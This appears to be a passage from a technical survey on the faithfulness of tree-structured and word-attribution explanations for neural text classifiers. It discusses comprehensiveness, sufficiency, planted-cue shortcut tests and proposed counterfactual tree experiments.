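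Shen and colleagues' second task was to identify the logical relation between two formulas made of "and", "or", "not" and six variables. They trained the model on formulas with up to six operations and tested it on longer ones. Its accuracy was 98 per cent with seven operations and 92 per cent with twelve, while an LSTM's fell from 88 to 69 per cent. Accuracy barely varied between runs, but tree F1 varied more, averaging 84.3 with a spread of 14.4. The models had grouped consecutive operations differently without changing the formula's meaning, much as (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4).

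Two runs of Ordered Memory can give the same answers by different valid routes, and each tree may describe its own run correctly. This is a problem for many tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests assume two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so different explanations for them count as evidence of unfaithfulness.

Success at these tasks doesn't carry over to sentiment. On the two-class sentiment treebank, Ordered Memory reached 90.4 per cent accuracy with ordinary word vectors, slightly below ST-Gumbel, which fails at ListOps.

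### When uninformative trees do harm

Trivial trees are sometimes worse than real ones in ordinary language too. In *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025) studied language models that generate the brackets of a parse tree along with the words. They trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on newspaper text and tested them on six kinds of grammatical construction. A model without brackets scored 64.1. Models with brackets scored 73.1 when the brackets came from a conventional parser, 54.2 when they were left-branching and 42.5 when they were right-branching.

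The trivial brackets lengthened the sequences and gave the network more computation, but this didn't help. The network needed the information in real parse trees, and it did worse with uninformative trees than with none. This rules out the general conclusion that a tree's shape makes no difference to neural networks. It doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues, since these tests were specifically about grammar and the trees came from a trained parser.

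In some of their models, Zhao and colleagues also prevented the network from bypassing the tree. Once the network has combined the words of a constituent into one vector, later steps can use only that vector, not the words themselves. With binary trees, this mask improved the grammar scores by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but it made the models worse at predicting text and much worse at summarization. One model's average ROUGE score, which measures overlap with human summaries, fell from 20.33 to 16.02, below the plain model's 18.82. Forcing a model to depend on its tree can therefore reduce its performance, at least when the composed vectors lose details that the task needs.

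### Trees trained to look right

Jiang and colleagues train their trees to resemble a conventional parser's, which might seem to weaken any claim that the trees are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar case, in which training a text generator on human explanations made its comments convincing without tying them to the classifier. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Strout and colleagues to support training explanations on annotations, while Jacovi and Goldberg cite the same paper as a case where plausibility dominates and faithfulness isn't guaranteed.

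The comparison isn't quite fair to the semantic tree. The parser loss changes the span scores that the classifier uses to weigh its derivations, rather than creating a second tree for display. Faithfulness depends on what the trained model does, not on where that behavior came from. A TreeLSTM that follows a conventional parser's tree can depend on it completely, even though the tree came from linguists.

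But the connection is looser than it could be. Jiang and colleagues wanted to train the full distribution over semantic trees to match the annotations, but found the calculation intractable. The parser loss therefore uses only the span scores, and the lexicon loss uses only the first word labels. A model can achieve a low loss on both while other scores determine its prediction. For example, the span scores might favour the parser's tree by 2 points while the direct score favours one verdict by 10.

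The extra training makes a plausible tree weaker evidence, because sensible phrases would appear whether or not they helped the classifier. With BERT, the parser loss changed the trees greatly but barely improved the predictions.

### Changing the tree after training

Shi, Hu, Zhao and their colleagues all changed the tree or the mask before training, which let the rest of the network adapt. A more direct test would keep the trained weights and change the tree at prediction time.

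*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for language models that write an intermediate structure, such as a marking rubric or a checklist, before they answer. The procedure uses only tasks where a fixed mechanism computes the answer from the structure, so each edit to the structure implies one correct answer. The experimenters either correct a faulty structure or substitute a counterfactual one, then check whether the model's answer changes to match.

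For an untagged tree, the equivalent test is to give the trained composer a different tree. Any unfamiliar tree might disturb the composer, so the test needs a control. The two faulty trees for "the film is not funny" provide one. They are equally far from the reference tree, but only the one that groups "is not" separates "not" from "funny". If the composer depends on the tree as a reader would assume, separating a negator from its phrase should change the prediction more often than harmless changes do. The test should measure how often the prediction changes rather than how often it becomes wrong, because Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels to judge faithfulness.

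Changing a label works differently in the two main models. In a label tree, the design determines the result, so replacing "navigate" on "drive there" with an empty label removes that request from the answer. In the vector model, replacing the vector for "not funny" with the one for "very funny" and recomputing the nodes above it would be more informative.

In a semantic tree, too, fixing every label and bracket determines the verdict, because the grammar then permits only one. The useful experiment is to fix one label and let the model infer the rest. For example, if "but" has to be a priority reducer instead of a riser, "but moving" loses priority in the natural bracketing and the verdict becomes negative. The model could instead attach "but" to "not funny", which would lower that phrase's priority and keep the verdict positive. If the probability moved to such trees, the role of "but"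 in the displayed tree wasn't necessary for the prediction.

The direct score is the easiest part to test, because an experimenter can delete it at the top node and recompute the verdict. With the original invented scores, the probability of a positive verdict would fall only from 0.93 to 0.89. With the altered scores, the verdict would switch from negative to positive, which would show that the direct score had made the tree negative.

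The encoder is harder to isolate. One could compute the vector for "not funny" from those two words alone, as Murty and colleagues did for transformers, and see whether the phrase keeps its label. But the encoder was trained on whole reviews, so some labels might change only because a two-word text is unlike its training data.

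## How do trees and word scores compare when faithfulness is measured?

A faithfulness test that changes the tree works only on models that have one. Comparing trees with word scores requires a test that works for both, and most such tests change the text and record the effect on the prediction.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two common measures come from DeYoung and colleagues. Both start from a rationale $r$, the words that an explanation picks out of a text $x$, and from the probability $p$ that the classifier gives to the class it predicted for the full text:

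$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the rationale is deleted, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is left, so, despite the name, a low value is good. Suppose a classifier gives "not funny but moving" a probability of 0.82 for positive, and compare two rationales of two words each:

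| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| but moving | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.90 | −0.08 |
| funny … moving | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.96 | −0.14 |

Comprehensiveness favours "but moving". Sufficiency favours "funny … moving", which does well only because leaving out "not" turns a criticism into praise.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such disagreements occur beyond this example. The two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and each can also disagree with a third measure, infidelity, which checks whether the scores predict how much the output changes. They argue that the measures test different claims. A rationale might be meant to show that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, or that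 those words are enough to support it, and the highlighting doesn't show which. A parse tree adds a claim about how the words combine, which neither of the two measures tests.

Word scores aren't rationales, so DeYoung and colleagues convert them by taking the highest-scoring words. They either take as many as people marked on average, or repeat the calculation for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words and average the results. The second version gave these figures for one BERT-based classifier of film reviews:

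| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME scored best of the three on both measures of faithfulness but agreed least with the words that people had marked. DeYoung and colleagues didn't apply these measures to models that predict from a selected rationale, because they considered such models faithful by construction. However, some selectors can encode the label in their choice of words, which is a reason to test such models anyway.

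### Texts that nobody would write

Both measures share the weakness of erasure, because the altered text may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, deleting "funny" and "moving" leaves "not but".

Comparing every method with random scores partly answers the objection that deletion produces strange texts, since random deletion produces them too. But some rationales leave stranger texts than others. A second reply is that the measures seem to work in practice. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses them because an earlier comparison with four other measures found that they ranked more faithful explanations higher. According to Shanklin and colleagues, that comparison counted how often each measure ranked a faithful explanation above a random one, which is a weak test of whether it can choose between two serious methods.

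The other replies involve changing the classifier. One procedure, ROAR, removes the supposedly important features from the data and retrains the model, so that incomplete texts are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the retrained model may rely on different words from the model that needed explaining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require that the explanation predict the effects of masking words and that the model have seen masked texts in training. This is the cleanest solution for a new model, but it doesn't help explain an existing one.

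Scores can also be unfair when the evaluation removes more text for one explanation than for another. A twelve-word rationale will usually have higher comprehensiveness than a three-word one, whatever its quality. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information. The problem grows as the explanations being compared become more varied. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that score single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer passages, and a pair of passages can cover much of a short text.

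Both measures also depend on the classifier, not just the explanation. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal texts, to identify alleged human-rights violations. They then trained it again with an extra penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. Classification performance didn't change, but the sufficiency of SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. A penalty based on shuffled word pairs had the same effect. SHAP may have described the second model less accurately, or that model may have needed more words to reach its prediction. The sufficiency score can't distinguish between these possibilities, so using it to compare explanations of different models can be misleading.

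### Does a plausible explanation have to be less faithful?

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, tested six attribution methods on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews, voice commands and newsgroup posts. In place of human experts, they used GPT-4, which ranked the words in each text by influence. It was given the text and the label but had no access to the classifier. An NLP researcher also ranked the words in several hundred texts, and these rankings correlated with GPT-4's at between 0.71 and 0.86.

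When BERT classified newsgroup posts, Shapley values had a comprehensiveness of 0.89, LIME 0.69, GPT-4 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.22. GPT-4 scored higher than integrated gradients even though it was guessing without access to the network. Lu and Ma conclude that explanations can be both faithful and plausible. That is reasonable for a classifier that has learned to use sensible words, but it wouldn't hold for one that relied on a message header, because nothing would lead GPT-4 to choose the header.

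The direct evidence for agreement is weaker. Shapley values and LIME shared over 60 per cent of their top four words with GPT-4 on film reviews and voice commands. But the film reviews explained for BERT averaged only 7.4 words, so two random sets of four words from a review that short would share about 54 per cent. Correlations between the full word rankings were weak.

A language model can also explain its own answer. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four open models, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, to classify a text. If the answer was right, they asked the model to list the words that supported it. These "self-explanations" come from a second request, so they don't show that the listed words took part in the first answer. The measure of agreement with people was Cohen's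 kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Task | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film reviews | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News reports of excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News reports of workers whose vulnerability was abused | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Evidence for claims about climate change | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The low figures don't necessarily mean that the models chose badly, because agreement between the human annotators on the climate task was only 0.36.

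To measure faithfulness on the first two datasets, Brandl and Eberle masked more and more words and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell relative to the alternative. They compared the models' rationales with human ones and with two gradient-based attribution methods. Masking the words in the models' rationales caused the steepest fall, especially over the first 5 to 10 per cent of the words. The attribution methods often gave high scores to structural tokens, such as the marker for the start of the text, and to bylines and dates in news reports.

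However, the comparison favoured the models' rationales. These were unordered sets of words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them by repeatedly choosing the words whose removal most lowered the model's preference for the right answer. The attribution methods had to use their own order. When the rationales were masked in random order, the early steep fall disappeared, so much of their advantage came from an ordering based on the same quantity as the test. Shanklin and colleagues' framework rules this out by not allowing the model's scores to be reused to choose which words to remove. The study also uses models much weaker than today's best and leaves out wrong answers, which often most need explaining.

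### Turning a tree into a ranking

The averaged version of comprehensiveness starts by deleting the most important 1 per cent of the words, but a tree, like an unordered list, doesn't rank its words by importance.

The phrases that supply the label could serve as a rationale. In a label tree for a spoken command, "drive there" could be the rationale for the label "navigate". But in most film reviews the label is probably on the top node, so the rationale would be the whole text. That explanation would be useless, even though its sufficiency of exactly 0 would look excellent.

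Hu and colleagues instead turn the label tree into a ranking of words. For a given label, they start at the top of the tree and compare the label's probability on the two children. They rank all the words under the child with the higher probability before the words under the other, then repeat the procedure inside each child. In the running review, if "but moving" is more likely to be positive than "not funny", "moving" more likely than "but", and "funny" more likely than "not", the ranking is "moving", "but", "funny", "not".

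Reducing a tree to a word ranking makes it testable but discards the structure that distinguishes it from word scores. The tree [not [funny [but moving]]] can produce the same ranking for "positive", even though its "not" applies to the rest of the review. A test that uses only the ranking therefore cannot determine which of the two trees the classifier followed.

Word scores can also be combined into scores for larger units. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, explain a language model's classifications with a simpler model that scores whole sentences. For a fair comparison, they combined the word scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and two other methods into sentence scores. Across three language models and four datasets, their method had an average comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients. Their simpler model classified about one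 text in eight differently from the language model, so its explanations can't always be right. But the conversion is useful for comparing word scores with trees, because word scores can be added up over constituents in the same way.

### Planting a cue

Deletion tests are run without an independent record of which words the classifier used. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difficulty with a film review containing the name "eastwood". They show four methods explaining the same prediction by the same BERT classifier. One method gave the name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle.

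Their solution is a shortcut test, which plants a cue in the training data so that the right answer is known in advance:

1. Choose a type of cue and invent tokens that never occur in the data.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the cue at random positions, and set each label according to the cue, whatever the text says. These copies make the dataset 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
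4. Test both on new texts that all contain a cue. The first should get nearly everything right and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Run each attribution method on the first classifier and check whether the cue is at the top of its ranking.

Bastings and colleagues used three types of cue. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, a token determined the label only if another special token was present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label, so that "#0 … #1" meant one label and "#1 … #0" the other. For the two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier could not rely on that token alone.

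The classifiers learned the cues almost perfectly, with at least 99.7 per cent accuracy in step 4, while classifiers trained on the original data reached 50 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

The main score is precision, the share of the cue's $k$ tokens that are among the top $k$ in the ranking, averaged over the test texts $D$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

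These are the results on SST-2:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
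| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The first method scores each word by the length of the gradient with respect to the word's vector, so the score is never negative. It was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM on two-token cues. No method was best for both networks, so a good result on one network is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

Small choices in applying a method mattered as much as the method itself. Averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision on BERT from about 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.45. Integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input on BERT when its blank input was a vector of zeros. The table shows the better version, which starts from BERT's mask symbol. LIME scored 0.88 on the token in context when it replaced words with the symbol for unknown words, and 0.62 when it used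 the mask symbol. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the mask symbol did worse because the classifier hadn't seen it while learning the task, which supports the objection about unfamiliar texts.

The test measures whether a method finds the cue, which a method can do without explaining how the cue works. Scoring tokens by gradient length identified both tokens of the ordered pair in every SST-2 text, but the scores don't show that the order determined the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that word scores don't reveal interactions, and they chose cues that a highlight could display. Each of their results comes from a single training run.

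### The planted-cue test on label trees

Hu and colleagues applied this test to their own classifier on SST-2 and CoLA, the collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Their cues were two sequences of four tokens, "#0 #1 #2 #3" for one label and "#4 #5 #6 #7" for the other. The specially trained classifiers again reached 100 per cent accuracy on texts with the cue, compared with about 50 per cent for classifiers without that training.

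They turned each label tree into a ranking and counted how many of the top four tokens belonged to the cue. For comparison, they ran integrated gradients on a BERT classifier, with the mask symbol as the blank input and 200 steps. The table shows precision in per cent after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Epochs | SST-2, label tree | SST-2, with top-down encoder | SST-2, integrated gradients | CoLA, label tree | CoLA, with top-down encoder | CoLA, integrated gradients |
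|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.31 | 97.31 | 72.94 | 99.11 | 99.23 | 99.68 |
| 3 | 95.10 | 98.76 | 67.15 | 99.30 | 99.95 | 96.91 |
| 5 | 93.46 | 77.06 | 69.21 | 98.95 | 99.64 | 90.01 |
| 7 | 93.23 | 93.03 | 57.03 | 98.25 | 100.00 | 86.36 |
| 9 | 87.44 | 80.76 | 66.20 | 98.83 | 100.00 | 86.29 |

The trees did better than the word scores in every row except the first one for CoLA. After nine epochs on SST-2, the basic label tree was 21 points ahead of integrated gradients, and the version with the top-down encoder was nearly 15 points ahead. But the top-down version fell by almost 22 points between the third and fifth epochs, recovered 16 and then lost 12, so the size of its lead depends heavily on when training stops.

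Hu and colleagues note that precision tended to fall as training went on. They suggest that the classifier learns the cue first and the meaning of ordinary words later. The cue's label matches the original text's label about half the time, and in those cases another phrase can become more probable than the cue. This explanation fits SST-2 better than CoLA, where the label trees hardly changed and one version improved.

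The ranking rule can make such a case look much worse than it is. Take "a truly moving film #0 #1 #2 #3", where the cue means positive. Suppose the four ordinary words form one node with a probability of 0.95 for positive, and the cue forms another with 0.93. The ordinary words then all rank above the cue, and precision is 0. If the cue's probability were 0.96, precision would be 100 per cent. The tree would look almost the same to a reader in both cases, with a positive label on each half.

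The explanation is easy to check by planting only cues that contradict the text. Bastings and colleagues did this for word scores and got results very similar to their main test's. If Hu and colleagues are right, the precision of their trees should rise on such texts.

They also report that the label on the cue was right in 100 per cent of cases, for both versions, both datasets and every epoch. A label counts as right if one node covers the whole cue and has the label that the cue stands for, however many other words the node contains. The top node always covers the cue, so if it counted, any classifier that put the right label there would get a perfect score. The result is more impressive if the nodes contained little besides the cue, but the percentage doesn't show whether they did.

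### Why the comparison isn't conclusive

The largest problem with this comparison, as with Hu and colleagues' test with hidden spans, is that integrated gradients explained BERT while the trees explained a different classifier. Bastings and colleagues had already shown that the choice of classifier can make a large difference. On SST-2, integrated gradients found all the single-token cues in the LSTM but only 71 per cent of them in BERT.

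Integrated gradients was also a weak baseline. In the earlier tests on BERT, the length of the gradient found at least 99 per cent of the cue tokens on SST-2, and LIME found 98 per cent of the single-token cues. Hu and colleagues used longer cues, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but gradient length or LIME might have matched the trees. Their results don't support a general claim that label trees are more faithful than word scores.

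The trees also had an advantage because the cue was four tokens that always occur side by side. Such tokens can form a single node, which the ranking rule then keeps together. The parser probably learned to group them easily, because it continued to learn from the raw text during training, and that text now contained thousands of copies of the same two phrases. It could have learned this grouping even if the phrases had no effect on the label.

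Finally, nobody knows whether the classifiers used all four tokens, because the accuracy check proves only that they used some part of the cue. Hu and colleagues don't describe any decoys, so "#0" always appeared with "#1", "#2" and "#3", and any one of them was enough to identify the label. Suppose BERT relied on "#2" alone. A perfectly faithful ranking would put "#2" first and could place the other three anywhere, so its precision might be only 25 per cent. A tree that labelled the whole phrase would score 100 per cent, even though three of its tokens had no effect.

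The result is useful but limited. The label trees gave a prominent place to a phrase that their own classifier certainly used in some form, without having been trained on the phrase's location.

### A fairer test

A fairer test would start by applying attribution methods to the tree classifier. LIME and Shapley values would work as usual. Gradient methods would also work once the parser has chosen a tree, because every later step from the word vectors to the label probabilities is differentiable. LIME and Shapley values involve removing words, which could make the parser choose another tree, so the test should run both methods twice, once with the original tree held fixed and once with a new tree for each altered text. The difference between a word's two scores would show how much of its effect comes from its influence on the parser.

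The comparison should include scores for phrases as well as words. One version could add up word scores over the constituents of the classifier's own tree, and another could use a method like HEDGE that finds its own phrases. If either did as well as the label tree, the tree's advantage over word scores would come from showing phrases, not from the classifier's labels for them. All the explanations should select the same number of words, by rules fixed before the test.

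The cues should vary in shape. Cues made of adjacent tokens favour a tree, but Bastings and colleagues let the two tokens of a pair be up to 50 tokens apart, and the smallest node containing both might then cover most of the text. Each cue should have decoys, and the experimenter should delete the cue's tokens one at a time to find which ones the trained classifier needs. The data should also contain a phrase that occurs as often as the real cue but is unrelated to the label. A parser would probably make this phrase a constituent, so the experimenter should check whether the tree also wrongly gives it a label.

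A cue that depends on scope would test what trees are supposed to add. Suppose that three invented words determine the label when they occur together. "Blick" is praise, "dax" reverses the praise that follows it, and "fep" ends the reach of "dax":

| Planted words | Label | Grouping that shows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| dax blick fep | negative | [[dax blick] fep] |
| dax fep blick | positive | [[dax fep] blick] |

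Both texts contain the same three words, so a ranking that puts them at the top gets a perfect score on both without explaining why the labels differ. A tree can show the difference by joining "dax" to "blick" only in the first text. For a fair comparison, attribution should include an interaction score for "dax" and "blick", which could show the same difference by being strong in the first text and close to zero in the second. Placing ordinary words between the planted ones would keep the classifier from memorizing two fixed phrases.

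The classifier might still learn the rule under another grouping, because a composer could store "dax" in a vector and apply it several steps later. The classifier would then have used that tree, but a reader couldn't work out the rule from it, so the test should count that as a failure to explain.

The same cue would be a hard test for the semantic tree of Jiang and colleagues. Their grammar has labels for praise and negation but none for a word that ends a negation. The natural solution would be to label "dax" a negator in the first text and neutral in the second. The resulting tree would lead to the right classification, but the reader couldn't see why the label changed, because the reason would be in the encoder.

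An experimenter should also confirm that the planted words have their intended effect before judging any explanation of that effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) follows this order for features inside a language model. It inserts a sentiment word, checks that the output moves in the expected direction, and identifies the features whose activity changed. It then switches those features off one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the effect. In a tree classifier, the equivalent of the last step would be to replace the vector for "dax blick" with that of a neutral phrase. If the prediction didn't change, the negative label on that node would be a poor explanation, even if it were in the right place.
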